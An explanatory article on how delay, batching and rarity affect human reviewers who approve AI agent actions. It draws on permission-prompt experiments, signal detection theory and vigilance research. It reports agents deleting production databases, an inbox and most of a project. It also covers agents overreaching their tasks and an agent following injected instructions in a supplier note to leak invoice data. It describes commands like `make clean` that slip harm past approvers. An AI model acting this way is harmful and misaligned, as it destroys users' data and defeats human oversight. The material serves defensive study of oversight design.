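# How approval latency and batching change what human reviewers catch

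## What do approval latency and batching mean, and how is a reviewer's catch rate measured?

An AI agent uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Some of these actions can do damage, so companies that build agents often have a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. People did this kind of work long before there were agents. Programmers approve one another's code, radiologists read screening scans, nurses respond to alarms, drug regulators go through reports of side effects, and moderators decide which posts stay online. All of these reviewers miss things, and how much they miss depends partly on how long items wait, how many arrive together, how rare the bad ones are, and how requests reach them.

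### A permission prompt

A permission prompt is a request to a person to allow or refuse one proposed agent action. For example, in the manual mode of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, the agent stops before any command that is not on a list of harmless ones, and a small box appears on the developer's screen. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the box contains the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can choose yes, yes to all commands of that form from now on, yes with an automatic check taking over later decisions, or no.

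A harmful request can look as routine as `npm test`, which nearly everyone should approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In a permission prompt, that deletion is one more line of text, and a developer has to work out which branches the pattern covers to know what the command would delete.

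With blocking approval, an action does not run until a person has decided whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's agent toolkit. When an agent calls a tool that the developer has marked as sensitive, the software records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the saved state of the run. The application collects a person's answer and resumes the same run from that state. The answer does not have to come quickly, because the developer can store the state, shut the program down and resume the run later.

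In asynchronous review, the agent either holds a doubtful action for a person to decide on later and carries on with other work, or acts at once and a person checks afterwards. These arrangements have very different risks, because in the second the action has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a compromise for medium-risk actions, in which the agent shows a notice and keeps working, and the user has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel before the action becomes final. The action therefore goes through even if the user never saw the notice.

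### Waiting time and looking time

Suppose an agent asks a developer at 10:00 for permission to delete some files. She is in a meeting and doesn't open the request until 10:40. She reads it for 20 seconds and refuses. The **approval latency**, the time between the request and the decision, is 40 minutes and 20 seconds. The **decision time**, the time she spends on the request, is 20 seconds.

Suppose the agent deletes the files at 10:00 without asking, and the reviewer looks at the log at 10:40. There is no approval latency because the agent didn't wait for approval. The 40 minutes are **review delay**, the time between an action taking effect and a person looking at it. During review delay the task continues and any damage can spread, whereas approval latency pauses the task while the files are still safe.

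When Meta (2022) tried to speed up its code review, its engineers tracked "Time In Review", the total time a code change spent waiting for reviewers to act. They worried that reducing it would encourage rubber-stamping, so they also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at the change. If Time In Review falls but Eyeball Time does not, reviewers are probably just starting sooner.

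Decision time is still a poor measure of care. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agent actions, half of which were malicious. Each volunteer used one of four screens. Those who saw a short description of the action took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those who saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps took 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%. Another group saw the facts from that log reorganized around the action's consequence, and they took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%. The difference in approvals between the last two groups could be chance, since its 95% interval includes zero, but the faster group showed no sign of doing worse.

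Terms vary between fields. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) notes that code-review researchers use "review delay" for the time from the first request to the first feedback. This wait comes before approval, so it belongs with approval latency, and anyone comparing figures across fields has to check which interval the researchers measured.

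### Three meanings of batching

People use "batching" for at least three things.

- **Many items in one sitting.** Meta built a feature that offers a reviewer the next code change as soon as they finish the last one, with video streaming as the inspiration. Review actions per day rose 17%. Each change still gets its own decision.
- **Much material under one decision.** *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the lines of code per human-submitted change rose 105.9% in a year, so one approval now covers about twice as much. Agents offer other ways to do this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which a person approves a whole plan and the agent skips the prompts for each step. The "don't ask again" button goes further still, because one answer then covers commands that nobody has seen yet.
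- **A fixed interval between reviews.** Someone checks the agent's work every evening, or every Monday. If actions happen evenly through the day and a person reviews them once every 24 hours, the review delay averages 12 hours and can reach 24.

Long review sittings, large changes and delayed review can occur together in a single workplace. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, which return finished code changes for review by morning. An engineer there may face several large, hours-old changes in a row. If she misses a fault, the cause might be the length of the sitting, the size of the change, or the night that has passed since anyone could have asked a question about it, and shorter sittings would help with only the first.

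### Catch rate, false alarm rate and the approval rate

The **catch rate** is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops or flags. The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that they stop or flag. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only the catches rewards people for being suspicious.

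Both rates also require someone to decide which items are truly bad, and people can disagree about that. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while 94.1% of the required actions went ahead. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of 34 people allowed it. They may have been careless, or they may have thought the call was a good idea. Without that action, the catch rate is 68%.

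The approval rate is much easier to collect, since it requires no judgement about which requests were bad. It is also nearly useless as a measure of vigilance. Take 1,000 requests of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99%. So when Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, the figure cannot by itself show whether they are reading them. Here are six reviewers facing the same 1,000 requests, with counts rounded:

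| Reviewer | Dangerous requests caught (of 10) | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Excellent, slightly too strict | 10 | 0 | 20 | 97.0% |
| Useless | 0 | 10 | 30 | 97.0% |
| 80% catch rate, 5% false alarm rate | 8 | 2 | 50 | 94.2% |
| The 80% reviewer, more lenient | 7 | 3 | 25 | 96.8% |
| The 80% reviewer, reading only half | 4 | 6 | 25 | 97.1% |

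The reviewer with the 80% catch rate is good at the job, but only about one in seven of her refusals stops something dangerous, because harmless requests are so common that the 5% of them she refuses far outnumber the dangerous requests. Her approval rate is also lower than the useless reviewer's, so ranking the two by approval rate would not tell a manager which one to trust.

### Telling a lenient reviewer from an inattentive one

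The reviewers in the last two rows of the table have almost the same approval rate and the same number of wrongful refusals, but one catches 7 dangerous requests and the other catches 4. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people distinguish signals from noise, explains the difference.

*Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains the theory with two overlapping bell curves. Here, one curve shows how dangerous harmless requests seem to the reviewer, and the other shows how dangerous the truly dangerous ones seem. Dangerous requests seem worse on average, but impressions vary, so some harmless requests seem worse than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses any request that seems worse than a certain threshold, called the **criterion**. Because the curves overlap, she will make some errors wherever she sets it. With a lower threshold, she catches more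 dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones.

**Sensitivity**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception, gives the usual formulas for sensitivity and for the criterion, c:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

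The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842, and z(0.05) is −1.645. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer refuses dangerous and harmless requests at the same rate. A higher c means she needs more evidence before she refuses.

For the reviewer with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or 2.49, and c is 0.40. Suppose she only becomes more lenient, and her false alarm rate halves to 2.5%. Her d′ is still 2.49, c rises to 0.72, and the formula gives a catch rate of 70%. She can tell the requests apart as well as before, but she is more willing to approve those she doubts, and an instruction to be stricter might reverse that.

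Suppose instead that she reads every second request as carefully as before and approves the others unread. Her false alarm rate also halves, to 2.5%, but her catch rate halves too, to 40%. Measured over all the requests, d′ drops to 1.71. Telling her to be stricter would not help her catch problems in the requests she never reads. This worry is realistic, since the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

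The same split helps with interpreting experiments. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses it to separate two possible effects of a long, rigorous-looking record of reasoning on an overseer. The record could make errors harder to spot, which would lower d′, or it could make the overseer quicker to reject everything, including sound work. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, both sensitivity and strictness increased. With the short description, volunteers caught 45% of malicious requests and refused 8.3% of harmless ones, a d′ of 1.26. With the screen built around consequences, they caught 75.8% and refused 14.2%, a d′ of 1.77. If the first group had become strict enough to refuse 14.2% of harmless requests, with no gain in sensitivity, they would have caught about 57% of malicious ones. Strictness can therefore account for about 12 points of the improvement, and the other 19 or so reflect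 better discrimination. These numbers are rough because only 20 people used each screen. Half the requests were malicious, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, a weakening response to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence, to matter more where violations are rare.

A lenient threshold can be the best one, depending on how common dangerous requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, the stricter setting (80% and 5%) is theoretically optimal for this reviewer when a miss is about 36 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the lenient setting is optimal when a miss is about 17 times as bad. For a command that could wipe a company's database, the ratio is surely far higher than either.

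Catch rates are hard to measure precisely from small samples. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 10 has an infinite z, so researchers commonly add half a hit to the count and one to the total, which turns 100% into 10.5/11, or about 95%. This makes z finite but doesn't make the estimate more precise. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%.

### Catching an action and preventing its harm

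A reviewer can spot a bad action and still be too late to stop it. Willison (2026) relayed the story of a user who told her agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox. She noticed the deletion as it happened, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. A review delay of one minute is too long when a deletion takes 9 seconds, so the outcome depended on whether anyone could reverse it. The hosting company, Railway, already held deletions made through its website for 48 hours, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. Deletions made through its API, which the agent used, ran immediately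 and had no undo option. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour window to the API.

The share of bad actions whose harm a review prevents is therefore the catch rate multiplied by the share of caught actions that someone can still stop or undo. Under blocking approval, that second share is close to 1, provided the software enforces the refusal. Under asynchronous review, it depends on the review delay. Suppose the reviewer with the 80% catch rate reads the log once a day, and the 10 dangerous actions are deletions spread evenly over the day. If deletions can be undone for 48 hours, she can reverse all 8 that she catches. If they can be undone for 12 hours, she can reverse about 4. If they are permanent immediately, she can reverse none. Even a successful reversal doesn't prevent harm that occurs before it. PocketOS got its data back, but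 its customers still went through a 30-hour outage.

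## How many dangerous actions do people catch when an AI agent asks permission?

In the largest of three experiments from the second half of 2026, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. In the two smaller ones, they stopped between 40% and 76% of harmful or unwanted actions, depending on how the request reached them.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but they didn't know which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

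Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic check in its auto mode, an AI classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like habituation, though it is weaker evidence than the overall catch rate. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one. If that number depended on how each tester worked, the testers who had answered 50 or more may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Even if habituation caused the whole decline, it would explain little of the low catch rate, because testers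 who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers doing their own work. Anthropic sells auto mode, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, while developers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read permission requests. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the figure could be too high or too low.

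Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that false alarm rate, nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity (d′) or tell how many skipped the text and how many read it and approved anyway. If they refused about 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, well below the 1.26 of the volunteers who saw only a short description in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

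Willison, an independent developer, accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behavior. He also points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of the same announcement's claim that auto mode stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### How much a person adds to the classifier

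Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053. Adding a person to every decision would raise the catch rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

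The gain is small partly because the testers caught so little, and partly because they mostly caught the same commands as the classifier. They refused 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have refused about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. Perhaps the most blatant commands were easy for both to catch and the rest were hard for both.

In real work, a person probably adds more than this. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it could treat a vague instruction like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) as permission for the agent to force-push, which overwrites the existing history.

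The user knows what she meant by "clean up", but a paid tester on an invented project doesn't. The experiment with 1,053 testers therefore measured how well people spot dangerous commands, but provided very little evidence of how well they spot commands they never intended. Some of the 52 real actions were in the test set because an Anthropic employee had refused them at the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those the classifier missed, but any it did miss were caught only by the person. With only 52 actions, a 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%, so it doesn't conflict with the 11% in the larger experiment.

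Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

### What users do in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This difference alone doesn't show that people review more carefully when one decision covers many actions, or that agents should therefore ask about plans.

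But plans and permission prompts differ in more than how much each decision covers. A plan arrives before the work begins, while the user is thinking about what she wants, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work already under way. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different approach, so many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger.

A plan also contains more to object to than a single step does. Suppose a user objects to 3% of steps and rejects any plan that contains a step she objects to. If her objections are independent, she will reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39). The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore arise even if she reviews plans no more carefully than single steps.

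The 97% also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Almost half of command-line users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files too. If a quarter of dangerous actions occurred in sessions with no prompts, catching 13.6% of the prompted ones would mean catching about 10% overall.

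The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The experienced users may have misplaced trust in the agent, or they may have learned where it can do little harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Others gave blanket approval but kept credentials or particular commands off-limits, or relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can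 reach. Among survey respondents, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission at all.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiment. If 48% of people read every request carefully, and careful readers recognize a clearly dangerous command, the catch rate should be at least 48%. We can't tell from self-reports whether the respondents overrate their own care, the paid testers were less careful, or careful reading misses more than one would expect.

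Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, most of them bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, the user had given blanket approval, letting actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some cases fell in both groups. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Because people file reports when something goes wrong, these reports don't show how often blanket approval ends well.

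Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weak evidence about the effect of permission prompts, because users chose their own mode and those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a standing rule, without anyone seeing a prompt.

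### Everyday actions in plain language

The 113 participants in Yan's experiment worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. The prompts contained no code and described the consequence directly, as in "Read your recent bank transactions" or "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip".

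Yan compared three ways of deciding on permissions:

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The designs with 10 or 11 prompts did not block more overreaching actions, which suggests that fewer prompts did not leave people with more attention for each one. The model's review gives stronger evidence of this, because the model passed all 7 overreaching actions to the person. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts these participants saw, yet they approved 46% of it. However, the whole session took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting 200 prompts to 20 could have a different effect.

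Participants in the standing-rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still received prompts for most decisions. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who received a prompt for every action.

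Participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw, so those two percentages don't show that writing rules makes people lax. Ten of the 35 chose "never" for private information, and the software then blocked requests to read their private messages without asking them. They would probably have refused those requests, but their refusals are missing from the count. Only the 23 people who had neither ruled out such access nor allowed it in advance saw the prompts about private messages, so comparing them with everyone in another group is misleading.

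Counting every overreaching action, whether or not it produced a prompt, removes this problem. By that count, the standing-rules group let through 148 of 245 actions (60.4%), still 20 percentage points more than the group with a prompt for every action. The missing refusals therefore explain only part of the difference.

In the comparison of whole designs, Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group. The later recruits did not create the gap, which was 25 points among the 94 people from the original random assignment. But only 16 of those 94 were in the standing-rules group. That is surprisingly few if each design was equally likely. Some people may have quit when they reached the extra step of writing rules, and those who stayed may have been more easygoing. The designs also differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference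 made people approve more.

Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In the standing-rules group, people later approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that matched something they had said the assistant should never do. They may have changed their minds when they saw a specific case, or approved it without much thought.

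### Harm that no single prompt reveals

Yan's participants could see from the permission prompt that the assistant wanted to read their bank transactions. Often the prompt doesn't show that sensitive data is involved. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions planted in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

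The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is the file's contents, which the agent added several steps earlier. A prompt at that step might not have helped, because writing rows into a file breaks no rule until someone sends the file. A user could read both prompts carefully, find nothing wrong with either, and still permit an action she had forbidden.

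A command can also cause harm through the code it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers run to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command removes only the build folder in one project but removes the source code and its history in another.

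A reviewer who sees only that command can't tell the dangerous project from the safe one, so her d′ is zero however carefully she reads. Stricter instructions, shorter sessions and better motivation can't fix this, because the fact she needs isn't on the screen.

Wu and colleagues tested automatic approvers on 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a twin in which the same command ran a harmless tool. Approvers that relied on the command's text treated the two versions alike. With each of the six existing systems tested, harm occurred in at least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, with another company's model as its classifier. The 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment therefore depends on the commands having been clearly dangerous.

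Wu and colleagues' own system first runs the command in an isolated container, gives an AI approver a report of what the command did, and reverses the changes if the approver rejects the command. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. The researchers did not test whether human approvers also benefit from such a report.

Zhong and colleagues found a real case in which the prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that could run anything hidden in the script. Willison worries about a malicious software package with instructions for agents to download some model files before running the tests. The download tool steals the user's data, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent it.

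### Giving the reviewer the missing evidence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people catch more when the screen includes the history. Their 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
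| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the consequence screen shows the user's restriction word for word. It also shows, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. This isn't labeled as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

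Unsafe approvals fell by 31 points, with about 22 points coming from adding information and 8 from arranging it. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence for showing reviewers the history is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular layout, although users of the consequence screen answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly than users of the log.

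Volunteers rated their workload at 43 or 44 out of 100 with the two screens that showed the full history, compared with 27 with the short description. At the median decision time, 100 requests would take 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 minutes with the short description. Few developers would accept an hour of approvals a day, so evidence this detailed is practical only for a small number of requests.

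The consequence screen did not help with every kind of harm. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, users of the log and users of the consequence screen each approved 7 of 30 malicious requests. These samples are too small to prove much, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of steps across several files.

The screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from. The volunteers saw correct statements, but in a separate test the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers catch 75.8% of the violations that the software explains to them and none of the others, the overall catch rate is about 68%. The software can also block actions without asking anyone. When it did, one agent carried out 6 unauthorized actions in 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104.

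### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Catch rate | Harmless or required actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | not published |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
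| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the others, even though a clearly dangerous command should be the easiest to catch. One likely reason is that dangerous commands were rarer in their test. A tester who had answered 50 harmless prompts had little reason to expect a dangerous one next, whereas about half the requests in the smaller experiments should have been refused.

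The wording also differed, since Yan's participants read sentences about money and private messages while Anthropic's testers read commands. Yan's catch rate also partly reflects personal preference, because someone who refuses a $25 airport lounge pass may just not want one.

The reviewers also had different jobs. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, and the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues only had to approve or deny. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts interrupted that work.

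A fourth experiment supports this last explanation. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. There were no permission prompts. When asked afterwards, 8.6% of people who saw only a fixed security notice reported something unusual, compared with 25% of those who received an alert that interrupted their work. One participant said they had missed any alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems". These attacks were subtler than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both experiments most people who were busy with something else missed the danger.

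None of these experiments varied prevalence, wording and task separately, so they don't show how much each contributes. Developers at work usually face the same conditions as the testers in Anthropic's experiment: dangerous requests are rare, the prompt displays a command, and they are busy with another task. Unlike the testers, they know what they asked for and have their own files to lose. Their catch rate could well be higher than 13.6%, but the 60% or 76% from the smaller experiments would be a poor estimate of it.

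## Does reviewing many items in a row lower detection?

Long runs lower detection quickly in some jobs and barely at all in others. People who watch for brief signals start missing more of them within about half an hour. Specialists who read breast X-rays can review 200 women's images in a row and find nearly as many cancers at the end as at the start. They seem to miss far more cancers when few women have one, so rarity is a bigger problem for them than long runs.

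### Watching for a signal that soon disappears

During the Second World War, radar operators began missing submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his clock test (1948), Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a hand that moved in single steps and reporting whenever it jumped two. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a pattern psychologists now call the **vigilance decrement**. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect.

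Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity (d′) during a long watch or only adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Broadbent and Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in d′. Parasuraman (1979) offered a way to reconcile these findings. He had people listen for a tone slightly louder than the others, and their d′ fell when 30 tones came each minute but not when 15 did. When they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, d′ did not fall at either rate. Sensitivity seemed to fall only when items came fast and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

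See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many slow or simple tasks. The average effect was 0.73, measured against the leftover variation in each experiment, so it can't be converted into a number of missed signals. They concluded that observers do lose some ability to discriminate.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are very rare. Suppose an observer starts with a 90% catch rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 4.4. She then becomes stricter, and her catch rate drops to 80% and her false alarm rate to 0.02%, which leaves her true d′ unchanged. But with only 300 harmless items in each period, she will probably raise no false alarms in either. The experimenter then sees only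 the drop in catches, and calculates that d′ fell from about 4.2 to 3.8.

Later work added a third possibility, that people miss items during temporary lapses of attention. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and attention lapses in one experiment. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger dataset, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. The stricter criterion is therefore the safest finding. Sensitivity probably also falls in fast tasks that rely on memory, but by less than the 1995 average suggests.

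*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments, such as Mackworth's, come and go, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Most reviewers of other people's work are in the same position as the medical reader, because a code change or a permission prompt also stays on the screen. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view.

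### Reading 200 women's X-rays in a row

In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They read in batches, typically of about 35 women. If readers tire and both read in the same order, they will both be at their worst for the women at the end of the batch. If one of them read in reverse order, those women would have one fresh reader.

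Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether changing the reading order affects cancer detection. Their CO-OPS trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centers. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, respectively. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the difference was below that, at 0.04 percentage points.

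The reversal could have failed for a reason other than steady vigilance. In 30 of the centers, for example, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. But the result was the same in the 16 centers that hid it, and individual readers' odds of detecting a cancer were almost identical for the first woman in a batch and the 40th. Their recall rate, however, fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

Forty women take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decrement to show. In practice, many readers go straight from one batch to the next. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, joined these consecutive batches together and followed readers for up to 200 women after a break of at least 20 minutes. They used a different definition of a session, so the recall rates don't match the earlier ones:

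| Women read since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

As a session went on, readers became faster and recalled fewer women, with no statistically significant change in the share of women in whom they found cancer. Even counting cancers that came to light within three years of a clear result, readers did not miss a larger share of cancers late in a session. Easier cases at the end don't explain the falling recall rate, because when two readers worked through the same batch in opposite orders, both recalled fewer women as they went on.

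Readers seem to adopt a stricter criterion without losing sensitivity (d′), but that should still make them miss some cancers. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers at the start. If she becomes strict enough to produce the observed drop in recalls and her d′ stays the same, the bell-curve model from signal detection theory predicts that she will catch about 74% by the 200th woman. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers avoid most of this loss because they start out so lenient that the extra women they recall at first have only minimal signs.

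The English data are consistent with a small fall in detection. For every five more women read, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to a fall of about 4% (interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise). An observational study of 610,104 women in Norway found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100. The two estimates are nearly the same, although the English researchers present theirs as a partial contrast to the Norwegian one. In Norway, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women and detected cancers by 0.2 per 1,000, so readers spared 50 women an unnecessary recall for each cancer they no longer flagged.

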